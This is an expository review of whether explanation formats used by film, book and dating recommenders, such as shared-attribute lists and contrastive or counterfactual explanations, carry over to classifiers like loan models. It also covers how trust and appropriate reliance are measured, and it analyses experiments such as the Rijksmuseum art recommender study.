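# Do explanation formats from recommender systems build trust in classifiers?

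## Recommenders, classifiers and the meaning of trust

A recommender picks or ranks items for a particular user by predicting what that user will like or choose. Streaming services use recommenders to suggest films, and shops use them to suggest products. Many show a short reason beside the suggestion, such as that the film is a western and the user likes westerns, or that the user enjoyed a similar film last month. A classifier is a model that assigns a case to one of a fixed set of categories, such as "approve" or "refuse" for a loan application. People who receive a classifier's output often want a reason too, and designers of recommenders have been writing reasons for more than twenty years, so their formats might also suit classifiers. Whether they do depends on what each kind of system computes, what information an explanation gives about that computation, and what "trust" means.

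### What goes in and what comes out

A film recommender uses a record of one user's behaviour (ratings, viewings, purchases) and data about the films or other users. It outputs a predicted rating for each film the user has not seen, or a list of those films ranked by predicted rating. Zhang and Chen (2020) describe two classic designs in their survey *Explainable Recommendation*. A content-based recommender matches descriptions of the films, such as genre, director and length, to a profile of the user. A collaborative recommender works from ratings alone. In its item-based version, two films are similar if their ratings across many users are similar, and the predicted rating for an unseen film is a weighted average of the ratings the user gave to similar films.

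Suppose a user gave film A five stars and film B three, and a new film has a similarity of 0.9 to A and 0.3 to B. The predicted rating is (0.9 × 5 + 0.3 × 3) ÷ (0.9 + 0.3), or 4.5 stars. "Because you liked film A" is a fair description of this calculation, since A contributed most of the total. Many later recommenders instead use latent factors, which are numerical dimensions that an algorithm learns from the ratings. These dimensions have no everyday meaning, so an explanation in words has to come from something other than the factors themselves.

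A loan classifier takes in one case as a set of attribute-value pairs, such as "income = 40,000". *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of one family of explanations, uses the running example of a mortgage applicant called Alice. Her bank's classifier takes in her income, credit score, education and age, and outputs a category, in her case a refusal. It uses no information about her tastes. The explanation may be for Alice, who wants to know what to do next, or for a loan officer, who must decide whether to accept the output.

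### The formats, in one sentence each

Five formats matter for the comparison. The samples below are invented, and each shows how the format might look in either setting.

| Format | Film recommender | Loan classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attributes | "This is a western from the 1990s, like several films you rated highly." | "Refused: income under 30,000 and two missed payments, like many earlier refusals." |
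| Similar item or case | "You liked film A, and this film resembles it." | "Refused: here is an earlier application much like this one, also a refusal." |
| Feature-based | "Genre counted most towards this suggestion, then the director." | "Credit score counted most towards the refusal, then income." |
| Contrastive | "This film rather than film B, because you rate westerns above thrillers." | "Refused rather than approved, because the credit score is below the usual range for approvals." |
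| Counterfactual | "With lower ratings from you for two westerns, this film would not have appeared." | "An income of 45,000 instead of 30,000 would have led to approval." |

A shared-attribute explanation lists the attribute-value pairs that the output shares with items the user liked or with earlier cases. A similar-case explanation, also called example-based, shows one or more whole items or cases and leaves the reader to find the resemblance.

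Feature-based explanations show which attributes of the input most influenced the output. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, describe two ways to get the attributes' weights. Some methods calculate them from the model's internals. Others fit a simpler model to the classifier's inputs and outputs and use the simpler model's weights, which makes the explanation easier to follow but loses some information. An explanation's fidelity is how accurately it reflects what the model computed. Writers on recommenders also use "feature-based" for a plain description of an item ("a drama by this director"), which may not give any weights.

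A contrastive explanation answers "why this output rather than that one?", and the alternative output is called the foil. Unlike a list of shared attributes, it describes a difference rather than a resemblance. A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the output. The loan sample in the table follows the pattern in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which compares an income of £30,000 with the £45,000 that would have secured the loan. "Credit score too low" gives Alice a reason for the refusal, while "10,000 dollars more income would have led to approval" gives her a target, provided the bank is still using the same classifier when she applies again.

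### What an explanation is for

Trust is only one aim a designer might have for any of these formats. *Evaluating the effectiveness of explanations for recommender systems* (Tintarev and Masthoff) sets out seven aims, now the standard list in the field. *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality* (Balog and Radlinski, 2020) describes ways to measure them, some from behaviour and some from questionnaires.

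| Aim | What the explanation should achieve | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Users see how the system works | Users rate whether they understand the basis of the suggestion |
| Scrutability | Users can tell the system it is wrong | Users rate whether they could give feedback on a misreading of their tastes |
| Trust | Users have more confidence in the system | Users rate whether the explanation helps them trust the suggestion |
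| Effectiveness | Users make good decisions | Change in a user's rating of an item after trying it |
| Persuasiveness | Users try or buy the item | Share of users who click |
| Efficiency | Users decide faster | Time taken to rate an item |
| Satisfaction | The system is easier or more pleasant to use | Users rate how much easier it is to choose |

The clearest difference is between persuading users and helping them make good decisions. To measure effectiveness, Tintarev and Masthoff have a user rate a film based on its explanation, watch it, and rate it again. If the explanation is good, the two ratings are close. For example, a viewer might read that a film stars a favourite actor and rate it six out of seven, then lower the rating to three after watching it, in which case the explanation was persuasive but misleading. Averaging the gaps between ratings can hide such errors. Gaps of +3,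 −3, +2 and −2 over four films have a mean of zero, although the viewer misjudged every film. Tintarev and Masthoff therefore also average the gaps without their signs, which gives 2.5 here.

Trust can also diverge from the other aims. Showing people how a system works may raise or lower their trust, depending on what they think of its workings. A user who learns that a film service matches on little more than the lead actor may well trust it less, and with good reason. People may also rate an explanation highly without changing their behaviour. In *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026) found that plain disclosure of sustainability information improved people's evaluations but didn't change what they chose.

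There is some evidence on the other side. Balog and Radlinski found that users' ratings of trust and persuasiveness were closely correlated, along with their ratings of effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. But users gave all of these ratings when they saw the explanation, so the correlation is between first impressions. Many had not yet seen the film and could not yet know whether the suggestion was any good.

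The same authors distinguish an explanation, which is an honest account of how the system arrived at a suggestion, from a justification, which is a plausible reason that may have nothing to do with the mechanism. "It is a funny comedy" can help someone choose a film even if the recommender used only other people's ratings and had no data on genre. That may be harmless when choosing a film, but an applicant refused by a classifier could spend a year fixing the wrong thing if the plausible reason they were given wasn't the real one.

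### Stated trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Most studies that report an effect on "trust" have measured one of three different things.

Self-reported trust is an attitude that people state in a questionnaire. *From latent factors to language* (2025), a study of film recommendations, used a single item on whether the explanation made users trust the system more to match their tastes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used four items on a seven-point scale, including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind."

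Reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output in one's own decisions. Schemmer and colleagues use the example of a bank adviser to show how it differs from trust. A client may distrust the adviser but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but reject a particular piece of advice as wrong. Measured attitudes and behaviour are only loosely related. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between people's stated reliance on an AI system and their agreement with its advice was 0.425, which leaves about four fifths of the variation in agreement unexplained. The students in *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) expressed little trust in AI answers but relied on them heavily.

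The simplest behavioural measures count how often people accept individual outputs. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and found two common measures of this kind, each used in eight studies. The agreement fraction is how often people's decisions match the advice, and the switch fraction is how often they change their first answer after seeing the advice. Neither measure depends on whether the advice was right, so someone who accepts all the advice, including the errors, gets a perfect agreement score.

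Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To measure it, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant answer alone, then see the advice, then give a final answer. They set aside every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell from such a case whether the person relied on the system or on their own judgement. (Casolin and colleagues make the same complaint about experiments that record only one, already assisted, decision.) Two ratios describe the cases that remain:

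- Relative AI reliance = cases in which the person switches from a wrong first answer to correct advice ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance = cases in which the person keeps a right first answer against wrong advice ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a person who could always tell good advice from bad would score 1 on both.

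In a hypothetical example, a loan officer judges 200 past applications for which the bank knows the right answer. The officer's first answer matches the classifier's in 140 of them. In another 40, the officer's first answer is wrong and the classifier's is right. The officer switches to the classifier's answer in 24 of these, so relative AI reliance is 24 ÷ 40 = 0.60. In the remaining 20, the officer's first answer is right and the classifier's is wrong. The officer keeps the first answer in 15 of these, so relative self-reliance is 15 ÷ 20 = 0.75.

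Suppose an explanation makes the officer more compliant, so that the officer switches to correct advice in 36 of the 40 cases and rejects wrong advice in only 3 of the 20. The ratios become 0.90 and 0.15. On the 60 disputed applications, the officer now follows the classifier 53 times instead of 29, which would look like a large success if only acceptance were counted. But the officer gets 39 final answers right in both conditions, one fewer than the 40 from following the classifier every time. Schemmer and colleagues' standard requires person and system together to beat either one alone, so neither condition achieves appropriate reliance.

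Calculating the ratios requires a correct answer. A film has no correct rating beyond the viewer's own opinion, so the closest equivalent for a recommender is the difference between the viewer's ratings before and after watching. A rise in "trust" may therefore mean something quite different in a film study than in a loan study.

### Three claims about transfer

Someone who holds that an explanation format transfers from recommenders to classifiers could mean any of three things, and they need very different evidence.

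The claim may be only that a program can generate the format for a classifier, which is easy to show. A bank with an archive of past applications can search it for refusals that share Alice's income band and payment history, and print the list. But this does not establish whether reading the list would make Alice or the loan officer trust the classifier more.

A stronger claim is that the format raises trust in the classifier, as it may have done in the recommender. Testing this requires an experiment that shows some people the classifier's output with the explanation and others the output alone. Researchers could measure trust with a questionnaire or by counting how often people accept the output, and the two measures can give different results.

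The most important question for anyone affected by a classifier's decisions is whether users' trust in it is warranted. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, call trust warranted when it is caused by the system's actual ability to do what the user expects of it. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust caused by a polished interface. A well-funded project may have both a good model and a polished interface, but if the interface is what wins users over, they would still trust the model if it got much worse. People can therefore have unwarranted trust in an excellent system, and asking them whether they trust it cannot show whether that trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring trust again. Warranted trust should rise and fall with the quality of the model.

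The two reliance ratios measure whether people can tell good advice from bad case by case. An explanation can increase acceptance without helping people do this. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations made people follow advice more often, with no measurable difference between correct and incorrect advice.

Jacovi and colleagues add that trust exists only where a person has something to lose. A loan officer who accepts a bad output risks a default, and an applicant risks an undeserved refusal, while a viewer who accepts a bad film suggestion loses an evening at most. The same score on the same questionnaire item could therefore reflect a much weaker commitment in one setting than in the other. An experiment that used one explanation format in both settings and measured trust the same way in each would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of the stakes. No such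 study appears to exist, so most of the evidence on transfer is indirect and comes from separate experiments on recommenders and on classifiers.

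## Why shared-attribute explanations describe similarity

The simplest recommenders need little extra computation to produce explanations. To rank films, they calculate how closely each new film resembles the films a user has liked, and the explanation is a short extract from that calculation. It describes what the suggested film has in common with those films, but usually leaves out how it differs from the others that the recommender could have suggested. Someone refused a loan would want to know about that kind of difference, such as how their application differed from those that were approved.

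### From ratings to a list of attributes

A content-based recommender gives each attribute a weight based on a user's past ratings. Suppose a user's ratings average 3.5 stars overall, 4.4 for heist films, 3.9 for films from the 1990s and 3.0 for musicals. One crude way to get weights is to subtract the overall average from each attribute's average, which gives +0.9 for heist, +0.4 for 1990s and −0.5 for musical. (Real recommenders usually fit all the weights together, so that a run of good heist films from the 1990s doesn't count twice.) To score a new film, the recommender adds up the weights of its attributes, so a heist film from the 1990s gets 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. To explain the suggestion, a program puts the attributes with positive weights in a sentence: "This is a heist film from the 1990s, like several films you rated highly."

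*Content-Based Book Recommending Using Learning for Text Categorization* (Mooney and Roy, 1999) describes LIBRA, a book recommender that does this mostly with words. The user rates some books from 1 to 10. For each word in the books' descriptions and reviews, LIBRA estimates how many times more likely the word is to appear in a book the user liked than in one the user disliked. The logarithm of that ratio is the word's "strength". A book's score is the sum of the strengths of its words, counting repeats, plus a constant that is the same for every book.

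LIBRA recommended David Deutsch's *The Fabric of Reality* to one reader of popular science and listed the twenty words that had contributed most to the recommendation. The top three were "multiverse" (75.12), "universes" (25.08) and "reality" (22.96). The reader could look up which rated books had given a word its strength. The strength of "universes" came largely from *The Life of the Cosmos*, which the reader had rated 10 and whose entry contained the word 15 times.

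These figures are actual terms of the sum, so the list has high fidelity for the words it includes. Some of those words explain little, such as "okay", which came seventh, and "reservations", which came eighth. It seems unlikely that anyone chooses a book for either. The list also includes only words that raised the score, so a reader can't see what counted against the book.

Mooney and Roy's book recommender, LIBRA, works as a classifier. It treats ratings of 6 to 10 as "positive" and 1 to 5 as "negative", and ranks books by their odds of being positive. It was therefore already generating explanations in this format for a classifier.

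### Naming a liked item

An item-based recommender needs even less extra work. The program finds the rated film that contributed most to the weighted average and prints its title. In *MoviExplain*, Symeonidis, Nanopoulos and Manolopoulos (2009) call this the "influence" style and a list of attributes the "keyword" style. Their film recommender combines the two by naming the attributes of the suggested film and then the films with those attributes that the user has already rated.

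Amazon has long used the influence style. *Explanations and User Control in Recommender Systems* (2019) describes how Amazon shows "Because you bought" beside a suggestion and lets customers give feedback on whether that reasoning should apply. Someone who once bought a toy for a nephew can therefore stop getting toy recommendations.

When the explanation is only a title, the reader has to guess how the films are similar, and the guess may be wrong. Shmaryahu, Shani and Shapira (2020), in *Post-hoc Explanations for Complex Model Recommendations using Simple Methods*, calculate similarity in two ways. Their content-based version compares the films' genres, directors and five leading actors. Their collaborative version divides the number of users who watched both films by the number who watched at least one. If 300 people watched both and 1,000 watched at least one, the similarity is 0.3. Two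 films could score well because they came out in the same week, but a user who reads "because you watched" will probably look for a common theme that may not exist.

### Which attributes make the list

A film or a dating profile has many attributes, and a short explanation has room for about three. In *Providing Explanations for Recommendations in Reciprocal Environments*, Kleinerman, Rosenfeld and Kraus (2018) tried two ways of choosing the top *k* attribute values for a dating site. For each value in the suggested person's profile, their "transparent" method counts the messages the user has sent to people with that value, then shows the *k* values with the highest counts. Their correlation method also uses the profiles that the user viewed but didn't message. For each value, it calculates the correlation between a viewed person having the value and the user messaging that person, then shows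 the *k* values with the highest correlations.

In their example, Bob has messaged 10 women, of whom 6 never smoke and 4 are slim. The recommender suggests Alice, who never smokes and is slim. If the explanation has room for only one attribute, the counting method shows "never smokes". But Bob had viewed 25 profiles, including 18 of non-smokers and 4 of slim women. He messaged a third of the non-smokers and all the slim women, so the correlation method shows "slim body".

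The correlations are about 0.53 for "slim body" and −0.22 for "never smokes". Bob messaged 4 of the 7 smokers he viewed, a higher rate than for the non-smokers. The counting method would therefore give "never smokes" as the reason for suggesting Alice to Bob, even though he, if anything, slightly avoids that trait.

Yet the counting method reflected the recommender more faithfully on the simulated site where Kleinerman and colleagues compared the two methods, because the recommender there used the same message counts. A list can be accurate about the recommender but misleading about the user, or the reverse. Kleinerman and colleagues chose the correlation method for their later experiments.

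Very common attributes cause the same problem. Verma, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *RecXplainer*, imagine a catalogue in which most films are in English. The explanation "Because it is in English" would fit nearly every film a user has liked or been recommended. The user would learn nothing from it, even though it would score very well on a measure of how many recommendations an explanation covers.

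### Two films with the same explanation

For the user with weights of +0.9 for heist, +0.4 for 1990s and −0.5 for musical, film A, a 1990s heist film, scores 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Film B, a 1990s heist musical, scores 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the recommender ranks it below A. The explanation for both films is "heist, 1990s", because those are the attributes they share with films the user liked. That explanation is true of both films, but it doesn't show why A ranks above B.

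The trouble is more general than this pair of films. The gap between two scores is

score(A) − score(B) = the sum, over all attributes, of weight × (value in A − value in B),

where the value is 1 if the film has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. An attribute that both films have contributes its weight × (1 − 1), which is zero. Heist and 1990s drop out, and the whole gap of 0.5 comes from "musical". The list consists entirely of attributes that make no difference to the order of the two films, and it omits the only one that does.

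Comparing lists of different lengths can also mislead. Film C is a heist film from the 1970s, a decade with a weight of zero for this user. It scores 0.9 and ranks above B, but its list has one attribute and B's has two, so anyone judging by the lists would put B first.

This is easy to fix, at least in a recommender this simple. The program already has the information that the usual sentence leaves out, so it could print every attribute with its weight, including the negative ones ("heist +0.9, 1990s +0.4, musical −0.5"). That would be a feature-based explanation, and a reader looking at both films could do the subtraction.

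### Facts and foils

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have learned about explanation, gives the best-known account of why this omission matters. According to Miller, someone who asks "why P?" is nearly always asking "why P rather than Q?" P is the fact and Q is the foil, which is usually what the person had expected and often goes unspoken.

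The same question can need different answers for different foils. In Miller's example, someone asks why Elizabeth opened a door and learns that she felt too warm. That answer works if the foil is keeping the door shut, but not if the foil is switching on the air conditioning, because feeling too warm is a reason to do that too. "Because it is a heist film" fails in the same way when the foil is film B.

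Contrastive answers can also be much shorter than complete ones. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. A complete explanation of why a picture counts as a spider would have to cover legs, eyes, wings and stinger. An answer to "Why a spider rather than a beetle?" only has to mention that the picture shows eight legs instead of six. The philosopher Peter Lipton, on whom Miller draws here, adds that a contrastive question makes sense only if the fact and the foil have a largely similar history, so that the differences stand out. On this view, shared attributes make films A and B worth comparing, but they can't answer the contrastive question.

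According to Miller, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber doubt that every why-question has a foil. They think people sometimes ask about a plain fact, typically out of curiosity, to learn how it came about. They also distinguish contrasts between objects (why does this film rank high and that one low?) from contrasts between properties of one object (why is this animal a spider rather than a beetle?). A ranking naturally raises questions about two objects, whereas a classifier's output raises questions about two labels for one case.

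In *Comparative Explanations for Recommendation*, Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues (2024) define a comparative explanation as one that compares two outcomes of the recommender, actual or possible. They exclude explanations such as "Like film X, which you loved", which compare the suggestion with a film the user has already rated. That film is part of the input and was not a candidate for the list, so it can't be the foil in a contrastive explanation.

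They then set out nine types of question that do compare outcomes. The table restates them for a music service. Listeners would ask the questions in the first column, and the musicians whose songs the service recommends would ask the rest.

| What the question is about | One listener's suggestions | Two songs by one artist | Two groups of listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Why did I get song A instead of song B? | Why do people get my song A but not my song B? | Why do older listeners get my song but not younger ones? |
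| Rank | Why is song A above song B in my list? | Why does my song A usually rank above my song B? | Why does my song rank higher in Europe than in the US? |
| Pattern | Why do I get more jazz than rock? | Why do people get my ballads more often than my dance tracks? | Why do my new songs go to listeners in Japan but not in the US? |

Some comparisons are left out on purpose because answering a question like "why did that user get this song when I didn't?" would reveal another person's listening habits.

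One of the cases that Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues invented closely resembles films A and B. A listener called Sarah sees two jazz tracks by the same artist, ranked first and seventh. A list of shared attributes would read "jazz, same artist" for both. They propose telling her instead that the service favours newer work and the top track is a recent release. Sarah then learns something about the recommender that she could not have learned from a description of her own tastes.

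### Why similarity won

Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026) observe in *Why This, Not That?* that recommender research still focuses mostly on explaining single items. Several reasons could explain this, some more convincing than others.

The algorithm has already computed the similarity, but that doesn't fully explain why shared-attribute explanations describe it. Describing a difference would take little extra computation, at least in recommenders with readable weights. In the film example, the contrastive answer takes one extra subtraction.

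A better reason is that users know their own past choices. Verma and colleagues note that explanations naming an earlier item are usually easy to grasp because the user has already dealt with that item. If the recommender suggests a film you have never heard of, a comparison with an old favourite helps more than a comparison with another unfamiliar film.

Often the user also has no foil in mind. Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues concede this for restaurant suggestions in an unfamiliar city, where a visitor is unlikely to have an alternative to ask about. Many users may not have a question at all. When Shmaryahu and colleagues put a button labelled "Why is this movie appropriate for me?" under their suggestions, participants clicked it for only 24% of the films. When they showed the opening words of an explanation instead, participants opened the rest 14% of the time. Some said afterwards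 that they hadn't noticed the option, so these figures probably understate people's curiosity. Still, they give little reason to think that many viewers wanted to know why film B came second. A user who knows the catalogue well, as Sarah does, is more likely to have a foil.

Another reason to describe similarity is that it helps to sell. Gedikli and colleagues include convincing a customer to buy among the aims of a good explanation. Miller also accepts that if the goal is to win someone's trust, a convincing explanation could sometimes matter more than the true cause. A list of only the matching attributes is well suited to persuasion. "You usually dislike musicals, and this is one" would help viewers decide but might make them less likely to click. A commercial motive can't fully explain the focus on similarity, though, because a shop can also sell a product by saying how it differs from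 another, as in "Cheaper than the other one, and with more memory."

Familiarity and the missing foil are the strongest of these reasons, and both concern someone choosing a film. Neither applies easily to a loan applicant, who has an obvious foil (approval) and may have no earlier applications to remember.

### Recommenders that explain by difference

For more than twenty years, some recommenders have explained their recommendations by pointing out differences. *Explanation in Recommender Systems* (McSherry, 2005) describes several that use case-based reasoning, which means they store product descriptions as "cases" and retrieve those closest to what the customer asks for. One of them, ExpertClerk, offers two contrasting products, telling the customer that "This blouse is more expensive but the material is silk" and that the other is cheaper but polyester. Another, First Case, recommends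 a computer by listing where it falls short of the request and then where it beats a named rival, for example on memory and price.

McSherry's Top Case recommends holidays and gives each attribute an importance weight: price 8, month 7, location 6, number of people 5, duration 4, type 3, accommodation 2 and transport 1, for a total of 36. To calculate a holiday's similarity to the request, it adds the weights of the attributes that match, gives partial credit for numeric values that are close, and divides the sum by 36.

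In McSherry's sample dialogue, a customer asks for a "wandering" holiday in August. The best holidays match both preferences and score (3 + 7) ÷ 36 = 0.28, and 972 competitors remain. The customer then answers three questions, choosing the Alps, a price of 500 and four people. One holiday now scores 0.8, and Top Case stops asking questions. It explains that this holiday differs from the request only in price (it costs 529) and is the best match whatever the customer prefers for transport, duration or accommodation.

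That last part compares the winner with every other holiday in the catalogue, and it follows from the arithmetic. One competitor, a week in the Alps for six people travelling by train, was already 0.10 behind before the customer asked for four people. Of the three attributes the customer hasn't mentioned, it differs from the winner only in transport, which is worth 1 ÷ 36, or about 0.03, so even asking for a train wouldn't close the gap. McSherry calls such a competitor "dominated" and proves a general test for it, so the program doesn't have to try every possible answer to the remaining questions.

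So the generalisation that recommenders explain by similarity holds for those that learn a user's tastes from past behaviour, but not for those that take stated requirements from a shopper comparing products. Top Case ranks by a weighted sum of similarities, much as the film recommender does, which is further evidence that the algorithm doesn't determine the form of the explanation.

The setting matters more, because a customer who has stated a request has given the system something to measure differences against. The products also have only a handful of attributes, and for many of these nearly everyone agrees on what is better, such as a lower price or more memory. ExpertClerk assumes that shoppers prefer silk to polyester, but a film recommender could not assume a shared preference between heist films and musicals.

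McSherry had already applied a related idea to classification in CBR Strategist, an earlier tool for diagnosing faults. It chooses each question as a doctor might, to confirm one diagnosis or eliminate a competing one, and can give that purpose as its reason for asking. McSherry leaves it to further research to determine whether Top Case's explanations make customers more confident.

### Lists that come from a second model

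In LIBRA and Top Case, the explanation comes from the same calculation as the ranking. Many modern recommenders can't produce explanations this way because they rank by latent factors and have no weight for "heist". Designers who want a readable explanation often add a separate program that generates one after the recommender has made its choice. These explanations are called post-hoc.

Shmaryahu and colleagues built their explanations from old, simple recommenders. After a complex model suggests a film, several simple methods score the same film. One matches its attributes to the user's profile, for example, and another looks for a similar film the user has liked. If a method's score passes a threshold, the program can show an explanation based on that method. At least one personal explanation was available for 65% of the suggestions. Explanations that cited a similar film were available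 for 52% when similarity was based on other people's viewing and 44% when it was based on content. Explanations that matched attributes to the user's profile were available for only 13%. The researchers set the thresholds by hand, and different thresholds would give different percentages. When no method passed, the program showed an uninformative sentence: "Our system predicts that this movie is a good match for you."

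In such cases, the two methods select the same film, but possibly for different reasons.

Verma and colleagues propose RecXplainer, a program that trains a second model to predict ratings from a film's attributes and the recommender's numerical summary of the user. The program then removes the attributes one at a time. In their illustration, the second model predicts 4.2 stars for a film with the genres crime, romance and documentary. Without crime the prediction falls to 3.2, without romance to 3.7 and without documentary to 3.9. Crime makes the biggest difference, so the explanation is that the user likes crime films.

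But the second model learns to reproduce the users' own ratings, not the recommender's predictions. Even a perfect fit would make it a good model of the user's tastes, not of the recommender. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that recommenders of the kind they explain usually don't use these attributes. The same gap appeared when Kleinerman and colleagues moved to a working dating site, where the recommender matched people by patterns in who had messaged whom, while the explanations listed attributes such as those in Alice's profile.

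A post-hoc list can still help someone choose a film. Shmaryahu and colleagues found that, among films whose explanations participants had not seen, those that shared enough content with a film the participant liked got an average rating of 4.4 out of 5, against 3.55 for films to which none of the simple methods applied. The shared content was a sign that the person would like the film, whatever had led the complex model to suggest it.

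Users may not mind this gap between explanation and mechanism either. The 207 participants in that study wanted explanations to be easy to understand, accurate, convincing and short. The only property they didn't consider important was a full account of the mechanism, even though half of them had taken a machine learning course. They also rated the empty fallback sentence almost as highly as explanations based on content shared with a film they liked, with averages of 3.66 and 3.74 out of 5.

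Putting a post-hoc explanation into contrastive form would not make it more faithful. Suppose a recommender ranks film A above film B only because more people with viewing habits similar to the user's watched A. A second program could detect that B is a musical and that the user dislikes musicals, and give that as the reason. This would answer "why A rather than B?" fluently but wrongly, because the recommender would have ranked the films the same way if B were not a musical.

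Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues conclude that nobody can legitimately answer a question about ranking after the fact, and that an answer must refer to the process that produced the order. This seems right about rationalisations, but slightly too strong in ruling out every explanation produced after the ranking. A program that runs afterwards can still experiment on the recommender, for instance by deleting films from the user's history until A and B change places, as the method in *Why This, Not That?* does. An explanation found that way depends on how the recommender actually behaves.

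## Experiments on trust in recommenders that list shared attributes

Few experiments have tested whether listing shared attributes makes people trust a recommender. The closest test, from 2008, used an art recommender built for the Rijksmuseum in Amsterdam. People who could see which attributes a suggested artwork shared with works they liked kept more of the suggestions, but they did not trust the recommender significantly more. Most later experiments compare one explanation with another, or measure how much people like an explanation instead of how much they trust the system.

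### The Rijksmuseum experiment

*The effects of transparency on trust...* (Cramer, Evers and colleagues, 2008) tested three versions of an art recommender. Museum staff had labelled each artwork with attributes such as its artist, place, period and themes. Participants rated artworks with one to three stars, and the recommender looked for other works with the attributes of those they had rated highly. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group could also click a "why?" link under each suggestion to see which attributes it shared with works they had rated positively. A third group saw the system's confidence, as a percentage, that each suggestion would interest them.

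Each participant chose six artworks for a short presentation about their taste. They could pick works they had seen while rating or works the recommender had suggested. The researchers then measured trust and acceptance separately. The trust score was the average response, on a seven-point scale, to ten statements such as "I can depend on the system" and "The system is deceptive," the latter scored in reverse.

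The researchers measured acceptance in two ways. They counted how many of the six chosen artworks the recommender had suggested. They also asked participants to imagine winning a free print from the half of the collection they hadn't seen. Participants could either spend two minutes leafing through a catalogue or let the recommender propose three works to choose from.

The table compares the 22 people who saw no explanation with the 19 who used the "why" link. The p-values are one-tailed, so each is the probability of a difference at least this large, in the predicted direction, if the link had no effect.

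| Outcome | No explanation | "Why" link | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of understanding the system (mean, 1 to 7) | 4.4 | 4.9 | .025 |
| Accurate share of statements about how it works (median) | 71% | 95% | .0065 |
| Perceived competence of the system (median, 1 to 7) | 4.0 | 4.5 | .310 |
| Suggestions among the six chosen works (median) | 1 | 2 | .013 |
| Intention to use the system again (median, 1 to 7) | 4.5 | 5.0 | .352 |
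| Preferred the recommender to the catalogue | 11 of 22 | 10 of 19 | not significant |
| Trust (median, 1 to 7) | 4.2 | 4.7 | .224 |

People clearly learned something from the list. The second row comes from interviews with 21 of the participants, in which three researchers checked the accuracy of what they said about the system. How well these participants thought they understood the system was unrelated to how well they actually understood it (a correlation of .005), so a questionnaire alone would have been a poor measure of their understanding.

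People with the link kept more suggestions but were no more willing to let the recommender choose a print. Across all 60 participants in the three groups, the number of suggestions kept did not correlate with choosing the recommender over the catalogue. These results make sense if the list works mainly as a description of the artwork. Learning that a painting shows musical instruments may make it more appealing to someone who likes that theme, but gives them little reason to expect the next suggestion to be good.

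Cramer and colleagues suggest several reasons why trust might not have risen. Visitors can judge a picture on sight, so choosing one takes hardly any trust, and a bad suggestion does little harm. The lists may also have exposed weaknesses in the recommender. Some participants didn't know what "militia paintings" were or why they should like them, while an art expert found the labels too simple. Others who saw only one or two shared attributes listed concluded that the system knew nothing else about the painting. When participants explained their own choices, they often mentioned colours, a sense of movement or family history, which the museum's labels didn't capture well.

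Cramer and colleagues point out that the people with the link did not rate the system as less competent. This suggests that exposed weaknesses were not the main reason, although a loss of confidence among some users could have cancelled out a gain among others.

### How far to rely on this result

With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest rise in trust. The trust scores had a standard deviation of 1.06, so the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 1.06 × √(1/22 + 1/19) = 0.33. If the list raised trust by half a point, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 45% of the time.

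A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded 22 of the 82 participants from the statistics. Some had received no suggestions or hadn't noticed them, some had technical problems, and some had the "why" link but never used it. It is reasonable to want to study people who read the explanation, but nobody knows who in the group without the link would have clicked on it, so that group still includes people with no interest in reasons.

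People who ask for reasons probably look longer at the suggestions, and they might keep more of them with or without a list. Some of the extra acceptance could therefore come from who remained in the group. The bias could raise or lower measured trust, since people may click "why?" out of interest or suspicion.

The acceptance result (p = .013) also narrowly misses significance after a common correction for multiple tests. The researchers compared the two groups on five outcomes besides understanding, and correcting for five tests lowers the significance threshold from .05 to .01. The group that saw only a percentage also kept a median of two suggestions, though it did not differ significantly from the group with no explanation. Its median trust score was 3.8, the lowest of the three groups.

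An older experiment supports the finding on acceptance. As Cramer and colleagues describe it, Herlocker and colleagues (2000) showed people 21 different explanations for a film recommendation and asked how likely they would be to see the film. A chart of other users' ratings was the most convincing. Explanations that cited similarity to films the user had already rated, or a favourite actress in the cast, also did well. Some explanations that people found hard to understand lowered acceptance. The experiment did not measure trust in the recommender.

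Later papers sometimes blur this distinction. Kleinerman and colleagues cite the Rijksmuseum experiment among studies showing that explanations increase acceptance, satisfaction and trust, although its trust result was not significant. Both they and Vig, in *Intelligent Tagging Interfaces* (2010), cite a 2002 study of music recommenders by Sinha and Swearingen as showing that explanations or transparency increase trust. According to Cramer and colleagues, that study found that people gave higher liking and confidence ratings to recommendations they found easier to understand. But liking a song may make it easier to understand why it was recommended.

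There is better evidence that explanations can raise trust in some recommenders. Cramer and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Benbasat (2007) with a recommender that asked shoppers what they needed from a digital camera. Explanations of how it used those needs to choose a camera raised shoppers' belief in its competence and goodwill towards them. *From latent factors to language* cites a study in which explanations of every type increased adolescents' trust in educational recommendations.

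Wang and Benbasat's explanations may have increased trust partly because a camera is expensive and hard to judge from a picture, so a shopper needs trust more than a museum visitor does. It may matter just as much that the explanations started from needs shoppers had just stated, rather than from attributes of things they had liked before.

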